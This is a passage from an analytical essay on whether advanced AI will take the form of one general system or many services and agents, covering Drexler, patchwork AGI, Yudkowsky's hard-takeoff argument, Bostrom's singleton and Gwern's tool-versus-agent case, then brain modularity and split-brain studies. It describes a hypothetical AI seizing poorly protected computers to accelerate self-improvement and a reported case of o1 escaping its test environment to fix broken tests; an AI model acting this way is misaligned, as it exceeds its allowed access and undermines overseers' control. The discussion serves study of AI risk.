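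Ngo objected to dividing intelligent work among separate services. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations and essays, which he kept revising as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the comments. He allows that an intelligent system can have parts, but he thinks people aren't clever enough to choose the best ones, so a system whose divisions people must specify, or even understand, will lose to one that learns its own. And if any useful piece of computation counts as a service, then so does each lobe of the brain, and Drexler's theory has little content left.

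Drexler defends the division of labour by pointing to human organisations. People can learn organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations separately because little in one depends on the others, and a manager who coordinates specialists needs only a small part of what each one knows. Drexler also cites a 2017 translation network that contained thousands of small "expert" networks and a component that selected among them. During training, the experts came to specialise in different features of language, which shows that dividing labour can be efficient even inside a neural network. But nobody assigned these specialities, and the experts all learned together in one system, so the example fits Ngo's view at least as well as Drexler's.

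Ngo's other objection is that teaching each specialised system separately would be wasteful. In the drug example, the planners, critics and reviewers all have to read scientific papers, understand chemistry and work out what the company wants. People use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks, and Ngo expected that it would be more efficient to put the shared faculties in one system, especially if that system could pick up new tasks as quickly as people do. Drexler answers that a shared ability can also be a service, so all three could use the same language service. That would work, but the more jobs depend on the shared service, the more of the collection's ability is in that service. The specialised services around it may end up as little more than instructions and tools.

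McCluskey was more sympathetic. He wondered whether people underrate collections of services, as they once underrated markets, because decentralised systems are hard to picture. But he noted that modularity seems to matter less in machine learning than in ordinary software, because developers often let a network relearn from scratch what it could have got from another component. As a test, he proposed that the main driving software of a self-driving car should contain more than ten independently trained modules if Drexler was right, and fewer if he was wrong. Ten is an arbitrary number, but somebody could at least check the prediction. McCluskey made a quick search and found no clear answer.

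Even if the parts stay separate, somebody might connect them into something that acts as one. Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary, asked why a person couldn't join a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and connect both to the internet. Shah replied that Drexler wouldn't call the result an AGI agent, since nobody would have trained it as a whole to pursue a single long-term goal. That may be right about Drexler's use of the term, but judged by control, the joined services would be one system for as long as they followed one plan. Ngo argued that whichever service coordinates the others would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to see long plans through, which makes it look a lot like the general agent that Drexler wanted to do without. Ngo guessed that Drexler would split the coordinator into smaller services too, but doubted that the split version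 could compete.

### What language models changed

Drexler revisited his report in 2023, when GPT-4 was new. He had argued in it that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, because its builders would have to fit every function into one system. He admitted that language models weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but one model could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that someone would probably build them.

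He still believed his overall theory fitted the facts well. He argued that general ability makes specialisation easier, because a developer can adapt one model to many roles with some extra training or just a prompt. This is true, but it changes the 2019 prediction, which was that narrow parts would together form a general system. If a general-purpose model in a narrow role also counts as a service, then the theory is compatible with one model doing nearly everything.

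So Drexler was largely wrong about breadth. His revised theory makes no clear prediction about the number of models, and it never made one about ownership. His remaining claim, about control, is that people can get the benefits of very capable AI from bounded tasks under human direction, without an agent that pursues its own goals. Language models haven't refuted that claim, which was always the one he cared about most.

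In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler goes further and writes that compound systems with many components "have become dominant". He supports this with one sentence from February 2024, in which Berkeley AI Research said only that such systems were producing more and more of the best results. That is a weaker claim than dominance, and early 2024 is a long time ago in this field. Drexler's claim also depends on what counts as a component. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came from a compound system, but all thousand of its agents ran the same model.

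### A patchwork of agents

Six years after Drexler's report, a group at Google DeepMind revived the idea in a different form. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that can perform any task that humans can routinely perform, and argues that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills. The network as a whole would meet the definition, though no single agent would.

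Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a group of agents producing a report on a company's finances. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B, which can search the web, to find market news and the company's official filings. Agent C specialises in reading documents and extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D can write and run code, and uses the figures and the news to analyse trends. Agent A then combines everything into a summary. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the group can do financial analysis although none of its members can.

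The example is less convincing than it looks, because the agents differ mainly in their tools. One capable agent with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code could do all four jobs in turn, and the group would no longer have a special ability. A task that no single agent could take over would support the hypothesis better. For example, several companies might each keep their data private and let only their own agent see it.

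Tomašev and colleagues also base their argument on the uneven skills of existing models, which can solve very hard problems but fail at easy ones. They add that most models can't complete software tasks that take a person three hours. That figure is out of date, since the strongest models of late 2026 often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As individual agents improve, a patchwork of them has less time to reach general capability before a single agent does.

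Their economic argument is that the best model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses use cheaper ones that are good enough. This doesn't depend on individual agents being weak. Suppose the best model costs $1 a task, a small one costs 5 cents, and the small one can handle 900 of every 1,000 tasks. Sending all 1,000 to the best model costs $1,000. Sending it only the 100 hard tasks and the rest to the small model costs $145, plus the cost of sorting them. These figures are invented, but savings of this kind could easily lead businesses to keep using many models. General capability still wouldn't come from the network, though, because the best model would do all 100 hard tasks.

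A patchwork could form gradually as agents acquire skills, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. It could even form without an orchestrator if agents could find one another and buy the skills they lacked. Shared communication standards matter a great deal because they let agents from different makers work together. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will stay sparse, but if it becomes nearly free, the network could grow faster than anyone can regulate it. Tomašev and colleagues would still call a network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it hired humans for narrow jobs but set its own objectives.

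There might be no clear moment when a patchwork of systems becomes an AGI, whereas a single system could be tested. The main sign would be a network routinely solving problems that none of its members can solve alone, across enough subjects to count as general. To detect this, Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete and measuring how often new collaborations produce new abilities. They would also look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information, which they call "intelligence cores".

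These signs would be hard to interpret. To show that no member could solve a problem alone, a tester would have to give each one the best available tools and instructions. The financial report shows how easily a group can seem to have an ability its members lack when this hasn't been done. A stable cluster of busy agents might only be doing a company's accounting. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the change may be continuous, in which case trends would be more useful than any threshold.

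Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler as a forerunner, but the patchwork they describe is much less orderly than his system of services. In Drexler's version, developers build each service for a known task and people choose among the plans. A patchwork can form without anyone intending it, and nobody may notice at first. Drexler also denies that a system of services has to behave like an agent, whereas Tomašev and colleagues think a group may have motives that none of its members has, as a corporation can. They therefore want controls on the market where agents trade as well as on the agents themselves.

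### The argument from evolution

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), an essay also published in *Science*, draws on history to argue that advanced AI will be a society of systems. It calls the idea of a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". It argues that each earlier explosion of intelligence produced a new social unit of thought rather than a better individual brain. Among primates, intelligence increased with the size of the group, not the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let knowledge build up over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy put some of that social intelligence into institutions. Sumerian grain accounting, for example, worked even though the scribe who kept the accounts didn't understand what they did for the economy.

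Evans and colleagues expect AI to continue the series. Language models learn from the written record of human social life, and the group cites its own experiments as evidence that some models reason by simulating a debate between several points of view. Agents can also copy themselves, give the copies different parts of a problem and recombine the results. So the group expects the next explosion to come from billions of people and perhaps trillions of agents working together in institutions, where the role would matter more than who fills it, just as different people can serve as a court's judge.

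Drexler would agree about roles, since his services also get their jobs from the structure around them. But he would not accept how Evans and colleagues reach that conclusion, because he regards biology as a poor guide to AI. Organisms had to survive and reproduce before they could do anything else, whereas developers select software for how well it does a task. Ngo does use evolution as a guide, but draws nearly the opposite lesson from Evans and colleagues. The only general intelligence we know of is a species of individuals who each pursue open-ended goals, so he expects AGI to consist of agents of that sort. Since three careful readers draw such different lessons from evolutionary history, it can't be a very clear guide to the form AGI will take.

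The primate evidence also fits the argument poorly. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar, whose work Evans and colleagues cite, proposed that primates evolved large brains because life in large groups was mentally demanding. If Dunbar is right, social life mattered partly because it produced better individual brains, the kind of upgrade that Evans and colleagues say didn't drive the earlier explosions. Later steps, such as writing and law, also relied on those brains. Chimpanzees live in groups but have developed neither.

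A bigger problem is that humans pooled their intelligence for reasons that may not apply to AI. A person learns slowly, dies within a century and can pass on knowledge only by showing, speaking or writing. Nobody can therefore master more than a small part of what a society knows, so specialists have to cooperate. A language model is trained on far more text than any person could read and can hold much of it in one set of parameters. Evans and colleagues describe those parameters as a compressed residue of human communication, but that is the work of a whole society gathered into one system, which is closer to the view they reject.

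The analogy does support a weaker prediction, that capable agents would also benefit from checks, records and a division of labour. Institutions helped people of roughly constant ability to achieve vastly more, and nothing suggests that capable agents would be an exception. Evans and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the way to more powerful AI is through richer social systems and not through one colossal oracle, but only if intelligence is inherently social. Even a society of a trillion agents could consist of copies of three models, or of one. Evolution offers no precedent for that case, because none of our ancestors could copy itself along with everything it knew.

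## The argument for one general system

Eliezer Yudkowsky sees human evolution as a reason to expect one very powerful mind. He thinks a modest change to the primate brain gave our ancestors an advantage in nearly everything, and that something similar could happen inside a single AI. Bostrom reaches a related conclusion from the timing of AI projects, and the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that competition will push developers to let AI systems act for themselves. Someone could accept any one of these arguments and reject the other two. In a newer version of the view, the one system is a single trained model, which might run as millions of copies.

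### What separated humans from chimpanzees

The comparison with chimpanzees comes from Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), a post in his debate with Hanson. It has four steps:

1. Humans and chimpanzees have very similar brains.
2. Humans can do vastly more, in almost every field.
3. So a few changes to a mind's design can improve it in many fields at once.
4. The development of AI could include a jump of the same kind.

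The similarity between the two species is easy to overstate. By Yudkowsky's figures, they share 95% of their DNA, and their brains have much the same overall anatomy. But a human brain is three times as large as that of a typical primate of our size, and its prefrontal cortex, an area important for planning, is six times as large.

Differences in brains can't explain all of the enormous gap in achievement. People who lived 30,000 years ago had brains much like ours but no writing, farms or engines.

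Yudkowsky wrote that this gap only "lightly suggests" a threshold, with general intelligence being like a machine that becomes far more powerful once it has its last gear. Five million years is long enough for many complicated changes, so humans might be the product of a long cascade of them. Or our ancestors might have become more curious and made better use of the brains they had, in which case he wouldn't expect the same jump in AI. He also admitted that this might not apply at all to minds that programmers build.

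Yudkowsky was more confident in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he called human intelligence "the icing on top of the cake that is chimpanzee intelligence". He would be astonished if engineers needed eighty years to build an AI equivalent to *Homo erectus*, an extinct human species with a smaller brain than ours, and then another ninety to reach human level. His reason was that evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from there to modern humans.

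Evolution is also very slow. A gene that gives its carriers a fitness advantage *s* takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread through a population of *N*. For an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, that is 2 × 13.1 / 0.03, or about 875 generations. If evolution could add the icing, engineers who had already made the cake should be able to add it fairly quickly.

This argument assumes that engineers will build minds in roughly the order that evolution did. Yudkowsky noted an exception in chess programs, which had overtaken human players without working at all like them. Language models are a much bigger exception, because they could write passable essays before any robot could move through a forest as well as a chimpanzee does.

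Hanson accepts that small differences in the brain mattered, but he thinks this was because of culture. In the 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that our mental modules differ only a little from those of other primates, but enough to let people pass on a lot of innovation. He told AI Impacts that, according to research on human uniqueness, language and cultural evolution came from several modest improvements to the brain, not from a clearly different architecture. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls the gap in understanding and technology "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". On this view, our ancestors gained symbolic language and began to build on one another's inventions, and no later species or machine can be the first to do so.

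The cultural explanation seriously weakens the idea that individual cleverness took off at some threshold, but it still leaves a different kind of threshold. A few modest changes had an enormous effect in almost every field because they improved one general ability, learning from others, which every field depends on. That is fairly close to what Yudkowsky needs for his argument. Vinding's "cannot be repeated" is also too strong. People pass on knowledge slowly and lose much of it in the process, so machines that could pass on everything they learned might open a second, similar gap.

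### An AI that improves its own design

Early humans could improve their tools but not their brains. Yudkowsky expects AI to be able to improve both its tools and its own mind, and he uses two equations to show the difference. A constant effort *m* produces steady growth, *y* = *mt*. If the results also add to the effort, then d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and *y* grows exponentially, as savings do with compound interest. He expects self-improvement to differ even more from past growth, because the system would also find better ways to improve itself.

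In 2013 he compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A nuclear reaction grows if *k*, roughly the number of new neutrons each neutron produces, is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without the delayed neutrons, output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*.

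For AI, *k* stands for how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky described three cases:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1):** returns shrink so fast that millions of artificial von Neumanns achieve only a little more than one.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1):** AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- **Explosion (*k* well above 1, with little delay):** one system rewrites its own software or obtains more hardware, and is far ahead before anyone can respond.

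Yudkowsky expects the explosion, and in the 2008 post he explained how even a slow start could lead to it. In his example, an AI running on a thousand processors works out that its planned improvements will take fifty years, so it rents more computers or takes over badly protected ones on the internet. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made its work only ten times as fast, the fifty years would become five. Every later improvement would then run on 10,000 times as much hardware.

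Readers of the post found weak points in Yudkowsky's argument that self-improvement would either peter out or explode. He had reasoned that only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would produce a gradual takeoff. One reader pointed out that the equation contains no such special case. Growth can happen at any speed, depending on *m*, and Yudkowsky gave no estimate of *m*. He replied to a similar objection that the speeds humans could keep up with are a tiny part of the possible range. That reply would hold if all speeds were equally likely, but another reader pointed out that humans would do all the early work and the AI would depend on the human economy for parts, so the process has to start at human speeds.

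One commenter predicted that an AI's core program would be short and already well optimised, while its mind would consist mostly of learned connections it could hardly understand. Modern models fit this description well, so a model can't easily improve itself by editing its code. It can help to build a better successor, which is the route Drexler described.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of training methods has grown about threefold a year over the past decade. They attribute this largely to many incremental changes, and much less to a few breakthroughs. This counts against the idea that most progress comes from a few deep insights. It doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because small improvements can compound too.

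### Keeping the lead

Even explosive growth wouldn't produce one dominant system if everybody shared in it. In the posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. The company keeps the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries.

The closest real case Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky thought the team had failed to take over because its output didn't feed back quickly enough into its own abilities; a mouse, for example, doesn't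 make the engineer who uses it much cleverer.

Yudkowsky gave a clearer account in 2013 of when a leader pulls away from its rivals. China's economy was growing faster than Australia's because China could cheaply import knowledge that other countries had produced. Knowledge crosses borders, so no country gets further and further ahead. Chimpanzees could not import the genes of early humans, so they kept falling behind. One AI system could likewise pull away from the rest if its improvements stayed inside it. If they spread to other systems, as industrial know-how spreads between countries, growth could be very fast and still leave many systems at a similar level.

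Yudkowsky also argued that one large mind would outperform many small ones. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one human. He took the fact that evolution gave humans one large brain, rather than several small ones, as evidence that minds work better undivided. He argued that a thousand scientists who had each read some of a field's papers would likewise achieve less than one who had read them all and could connect their contents directly, because conversation carries very little information compared with the connections inside a brain.

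A reader objected that evolution had no gradual route to four heads, and thought that two arguing halves of one brain would be a fairer test. Yudkowsky correctly complained that believers in the wisdom of groups had never compared a hundred humans with one mind with a brain fifty times the size of a human's, though he hadn't made the comparison either.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, in 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side of the argument about speed.

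### From a head start to a singleton

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* is mainly about timing. He compares an AI project with two fixed levels of ability, that of a typical adult with ordinary technology and that of all humanity combined. Between these levels, the system may reach a "crossover", after which most of its further improvement comes from its own work. A fast takeoff would last minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

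In passages that Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, Bostrom writes that "a fast or medium takeoff looks more likely". He adds that, unless projects collaborate extensively beforehand, one of them is likely to go through the transition alone, gain a decisive strategic advantage and become a singleton.

The conclusion depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the leading project and the next. Bostrom expected gaps like those between the countries that built nuclear weapons or rockets, which lasted years or decades. Suppose two projects follow the same exponential path six months apart.

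| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage with a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| One year | 1.4 times |
| One month | 64 times |
| One week | About 67 million times |

These invented cases simplify by treating capability as a single quantity, but they show why Bostrom pays so much attention to speed. A six-month lead that is ordinary in a slow takeoff is overwhelming in a very fast one.

Hanson pointed out that Bostrom's comparison between the project and humanity fixes humanity's combined ability at its present level, which his graph shows as a flat line. But the rest of the world would keep improving its own software during the takeoff, so a project that passed today's level might still be behind the rest of the world.

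The argument that a singleton will emerge depends on more than speed. Some of its premises are about what a system can do, and others are about who uses that ability and for what.

| Premise | What it concerns | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| A system goes quickly from human level to far beyond it | Capability | Progress has to wait for experiments or hardware |
| The takeoff is short compared with the gap to the next project | Capability | Rivals are close behind, or copy the advance |
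| The leader's ability is enough to dominate everyone else | Capability, compared with others' defences | Other countries can still retaliate |
| The system or its owners use the advantage | Control | They hold back, or a government stops them |
| A single agency stays in charge afterwards | Control | The owners split, or copies of the system pursue different aims |

The control premises need their own arguments, because a very capable system may have no aims beyond the task it is given. Its owners could still use it to dominate others, but then the singleton would be a company or a state. The capability premises don't require a unitary system either, so someone who accepts the whole table could still agree with Drexler about how people will build AI.

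### Why tools become agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could remain a tool. In his sense, a tool calculates which action would best meet some criterion and displays the result, while an agent makes the same calculation and then acts. Google Maps is a tool because it scores several routes and the driver chooses one.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which was online by 2017, Gwern argues that people won't be content with tools for long. His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which describes how much one slow step limits the speed of a whole process. If a person's approval takes up a fraction *h* of the time for each decision, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if a human supervisor causes half of a trading program's delay, speeding up the program can at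 most double the overall speed.

Human supervision also reduced quality in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, players chose most of the moves themselves and used the programs to check for blunders. By about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

Gwern also argues that making choices helps a system learn. Suppose a program has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. If it receives measurements at random temperatures, it will need about a thousand of them. If it chooses the temperatures, it can start at 500, check whether the material has melted, and halve the range each time. It then needs only ten measurements, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, the number of examples needed falls from on the order of 1/ε to log(1/ε),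 where ε is the acceptable error.

Gwern gives many examples from machine learning of programs that choose which parts of an image to examine or how long to spend on a problem. The original AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves and then rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so Gwern concludes that the best agent can always match the best tool, provided the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

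"Action" is a broad term here. A program that chooses its own measurements has more freedom than one that doesn't, but it can still stop when it has found the melting point. The argument from learning therefore shows that developers have good reason to let systems make more of their own choices, but not that the systems will have open-ended goals. Neither argument shows that the systems will be general. Both arguments could hold in a world of many narrow agents, and Drexler already counted a self-driving car as a service.

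The economic prediction has held up well. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on their 2025 book's website, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that AI companies are trying to make their models more agentic because users want it. They also think that training a model to be more effective tends to make it act more like an agent. They cite OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix some broken tests.

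The prediction about learning has a more mixed record. Language models got much of their general knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, which is a very tool-like way to learn. But Gwern later noted that GPT-3, which was trained this way, could imitate agents well. A good enough tool may become an agent with little more than instructions and a way to act.

### One model, many copies

None of these arguments requires the dominant system to be a single running program. Richard Ngo, who criticised Drexler's AI services proposal, has described a general AI that its developers copy to form a collective able to do far more than the original. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Transformative AI and Firms*, the economists Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025) use that image to describe transformative AI and ask how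 companies would adapt if it existed in every field.

The number of copies could be enormous. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if recent trends lasted another decade, effective computing power would grow by a factor of 10 billion. For every copy that can run today, there could then be more copies than there are people. They caution that more advanced models might each need much more computing power, which would reduce the number.

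The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the most detailed account of how such a collective could work. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), he imagines Google with an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Copies of this AI replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the company's code and handle every negotiation. A central version, "mega-Sundar", sends out specialised copies and absorbs what they learn.

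Human organisations can't do this, because people have to teach one another and a lot of unspoken knowledge is lost when they retire. Patel suggests several ways copies could share what they learn more effectively. The central model could train on the records of all the others, as Tesla's driving system can learn from millions of drivers. Copies could send one another their internal representations, the numbers a network computes before it produces any words. Developers might even edit the central model's parameters to add a particular insight. If one copy learned how to settle a certain kind of dispute, all of them could know how by the next day.

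This would also answer Yudkowsky's point about the scientists. He thought a group was much weaker than one large mind because its members could communicate only in words. A group of copies that could directly share what they had learned would have much of the unity of a single mind.

The copies in Patel's firm specialise, so the one that runs a data centre knows far more about cooling than the one that negotiates contracts. But they all come from the same model and return what they learn to it, so these differences are temporary. Patel expects the copies to specialise in complex skills, which take up a lot of a model's capacity, but to share most of their factual knowledge. A model with 7 billion parameters already knows more about both physics and plumbing than a person who is an expert in neither. If human-level intelligence takes more than a trillion parameters, general knowledge would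 occupy less than 1% of them, so there would be little reason to leave it out. Drexler's services, by contrast, could come from entirely separate models.

Patel gives himself only a 25% chance of being roughly right, and the merging is the most speculative part. The thousand Anthropic agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem shared their results through written notes in a database, much as office workers might. Patel also claims that a firm of copies would have no employees pursuing their own aims. That is too optimistic, because copies with different instructions can conflict, as they did in Anthropic's software-rewriting test.

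Patel doesn't assume that one firm would own everything. Easier communication inside a firm should let it grow much larger, but every firm needs an outside measure of whether its plans work, and he expects markets to keep providing one. On his view, each firm would therefore have one model and unified control, while ownership of the economy would stay divided.

### Sutskever on competition

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, expects AI systems to become more different from one another. "Competition loves specialization," he told Patel in November 2025, citing markets and evolution as examples. He predicted that different companies' AIs would be much better in different complicated areas of the economy, and that one company would be "really good at litigation".

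The specialisation Sutskever described comes from experience, not from any limit on what the systems could learn, though out of context his description sounds like support for a society of narrow systems. He did say that a superintelligent AI can be narrow and still useful. But earlier in the interview he had compared a superintelligence to a brilliant, eager fifteen-year-old who knows very little, and agreed with Patel that it would be a mind that can learn every job.

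Patel asked whether such a mind wouldn't learn everything. Sutskever answered that it could, but that each company would already have put a huge amount of computing power and experience into its own field, and its rivals wouldn't want to start learning the same things. This makes economic sense, because a company that has already paid to train an expert litigator can cut its prices until a newcomer couldn't recover the same cost.

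Patel replied that this requires several companies to have such a learner at about the same time. If one company gets it first, it can put a copy into every job before any specialist is established. Sutskever called this "a valid argument" but said his "strong intuition" was that things wouldn't go that way. A better reason for doubt is the point he had just made, that when one AI company makes an advance, others have so far produced something similar after a while and pushed prices down. Who is right depends on whether rivals would catch up before the first company's copies had learned most of the valuable jobs.

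Sutskever also doubted the value of running many copies of the same AI. When Patel asked about a million copies of him working in a data centre, Sutskever expected diminishing returns, because research benefits from people who think differently. He said existing language models are strikingly similar because their developers use the same data for the first stage of training, and that differences begin to appear in the later stages. If he is right, even a company with no competitors would have a reason to train several different models instead of running more copies of its best one.

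## Is the human mind one thing or many?

Hanson and Yudkowsky both appeal to the human mind. Hanson describes it as a large stock of modules, while Yudkowsky takes the fact that each of us has one large brain as evidence that minds work better undivided. They could both be right, because a mind can be unified in one respect and divided in another. Three respects matter here:

- **Awareness and action:** does one stream of experience direct everything the body does?
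- **Ability:** does one general capacity lie behind skill at many different tasks?
- **Goals:** does the whole mind pursue the same ends?

A mind can be unified in its abilities, its actions or its goals. In most people these kinds of unity go together closely enough that nobody needs to distinguish them, but AI can easily have one without the others. A thousand copies of one model, for example, have the same abilities, but they act separately and may have conflicting goals.

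### Modules and brain injuries

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language rely on modules that work fast, automatically and without access to most of what a person knows. Visual illusions are the usual example. Two lines of equal length look unequal if one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has reversed arrowheads, even after the viewer has measured them. Fodor thought reasoning was general rather than modular, because anything a person knows might bear on what to believe. A fact about botany, for example, could help to settle a question in astronomy.

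Later authors extended the idea of modules to reasoning itself, a view known as massive modularity. The psychologist Leda Cosmides supported it with a puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. If the rule is about letters and numbers, most people choose wrongly. If it is about who may drink alcohol, and the cards show customers' drinks and ages, most people choose correctly, though the logic looks the same. Cosmides inferred that people have a module for catching cheats. Critics reply that the two puzzles involve different tasks, since looking for people who break a law isn't the same as testing whether a statement is true.

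Brain injuries are better evidence for separate parts, because they can remove one ability and spare the others. In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca described a patient who understood speech but could say little except "tan". After surgeons removed part of Henry Molaison's brain in 1953 to control his epilepsy, he could no longer form lasting memories of events. His intelligence survived, so he was like the expert Drexler imagined, who can solve problems but can't remember new ones. Molaison also got better from day to day at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although he never remembered practising. So there are at least two separable kinds of learning, which slightly supports Hanson's claim that there are hundreds.

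Separate parts of the mind need not have evolved separately, though. Some strokes leave people able to write a sentence but unable to read it back. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so evolution can't have produced a module for reading. In *AI Is Evolving*, Google executives Agüera y Arcas and Manyika use the brain area that specialises in reading to argue that all areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, start with the same general learning method and then specialise. They add that large neural networks also develop specialised modules during training, even when nobody has built them in.

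The reading area alone doesn't justify how confident they are in a single learning method, since areas of the cortex also differ in their wiring and in the signals they receive. But the example shows that a general learner can produce a specialised module, as Open Philanthropy's staff suggested to Hanson.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky took the idea that the mind is made of parts furthest in *The Society of Mind* (1986). The book grew out of attempts he began with his colleague Seymour Papert to make a machine build with children's blocks, using a camera and a robotic arm. Minsky divided the job among tiny processes that have no understanding. He called them agents, though they are closer to modules than to AI agents. One agent adds a block to a tower by calling on others that find a block, get it and put it in place. Minsky thought intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any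 single, perfect principle".

The book offers a way to think about minds rather than experimental evidence, and it doesn't match its agents to parts of the brain. Still, it is a reply to the view that a general mind must contain a general part. It gives less support to Drexler's model of AI services, because Minsky's block-finder, unlike a translation service, has no use by itself.

### When surgeons divide the brain

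The two halves of the brain, the hemispheres, communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to treat severe epilepsy. Each hemisphere sees the opposite side of the visual field and mostly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left one can speak. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes what can happen when a split-brain patient sees the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient reports only "dog" but draws a fire with the left hand, and never combines the two words into "hot dog".

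According to many textbooks, split-brain patients have two minds. *Split brain* (Pinto and colleagues, 2017) challenged this with extensive tests on two patients. Neither could compare pictures on opposite sides of the visual field, so their perception was divided. But both could respond to something on either side with either hand or in words, so Pinto and colleagues concluded that each patient still had one consciousness.

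de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, a review that researchers from both sides of the dispute wrote together, agree that perception is largely split while the control of action can remain unified. They give three possible explanations, which could all be true. Deeper connections survive the surgery. Each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. And the hemispheres can send each other signals through the body, for instance when a slight movement of the eyes tells one of them where the other has seen something. Known as cross-cueing, this could make two minds look like one.

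The reviewers concluded that the evidence couldn't settle whether a patient has one mind or two, and proposed a test. A patient would choose one of four options by imagining something, while a scanner read each hemisphere's choice separately. If the patient had two independent minds, the choices would match only about a quarter of the time.

Bekir and colleagues have since tested three new patients with a completely cut corpus callosum and found the classic division. One of them, TJ, correctly located all 26 touches when she answered with the touched hand. When she had to point to the same place on her other hand, she got 4 out of 30, no better than guessing. She couldn't arrange coloured blocks into a simple square with her right hand, and said something was wrong with her vision. She then built most of the patterns easily with her left hand. These were short bedside tests, and she tried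 the blocks only twice with her right hand, but the touch results are hard to explain if her hands shared the information.

A fourth patient kept about one centimetre of the corpus callosum and showed no division on any test. He located touches perfectly, even across hands, although scientists associate the surviving fibres mainly with vision. The researchers tested him about six years after surgery, so his brain may have had time to reorganise. The university's news article, *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), said that minimal connections can "unify consciousness", but the tests measured behaviour, and the reviewers said nobody knew how to settle the question of consciousness.

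The behaviour is more useful for the dispute about AI anyway. It suggests that two capable systems can act as one if the connection between them is good enough, even if it is much smaller than the natural one. This only slightly weakens Yudkowsky's argument that one large mind must outperform several smaller ones, because even one centimetre of the corpus callosum probably contains millions of fibres, which carry far more than a conversation does. Written notes between AI agents are closer to cross-cueing. If copies exchanged their internal representations, as Patel proposes, that would be closer to the surviving fibres.

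### The general factor in test scores

Evidence that human ability is unified comes mainly from mental tests. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. For example, people who are good at maths puzzles are more likely than others to have a large vocabulary. Spearman proposed that a general intelligence, *g*, explains this pattern. Richard Haier, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, calls the pattern "the most replicated finding in all of psychology", as quoted in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024). Researchers measure it by finding the weighted total of test scores that best captures the differences between people. That total typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which also looks for a common factor in the test scores of AI models.

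The English psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that the scores could be explained without a general ability (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009, *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*). Hanson made the same point in passing a century later. Suppose the mind has *N* modules whose quality varies from person to person. The modules' qualities are independent of one another, and each has variance *v*. A test score is the sum of the qualities of the modules the test uses. One test uses a random share *p*₁ of the modules and another a random share *p*₂.

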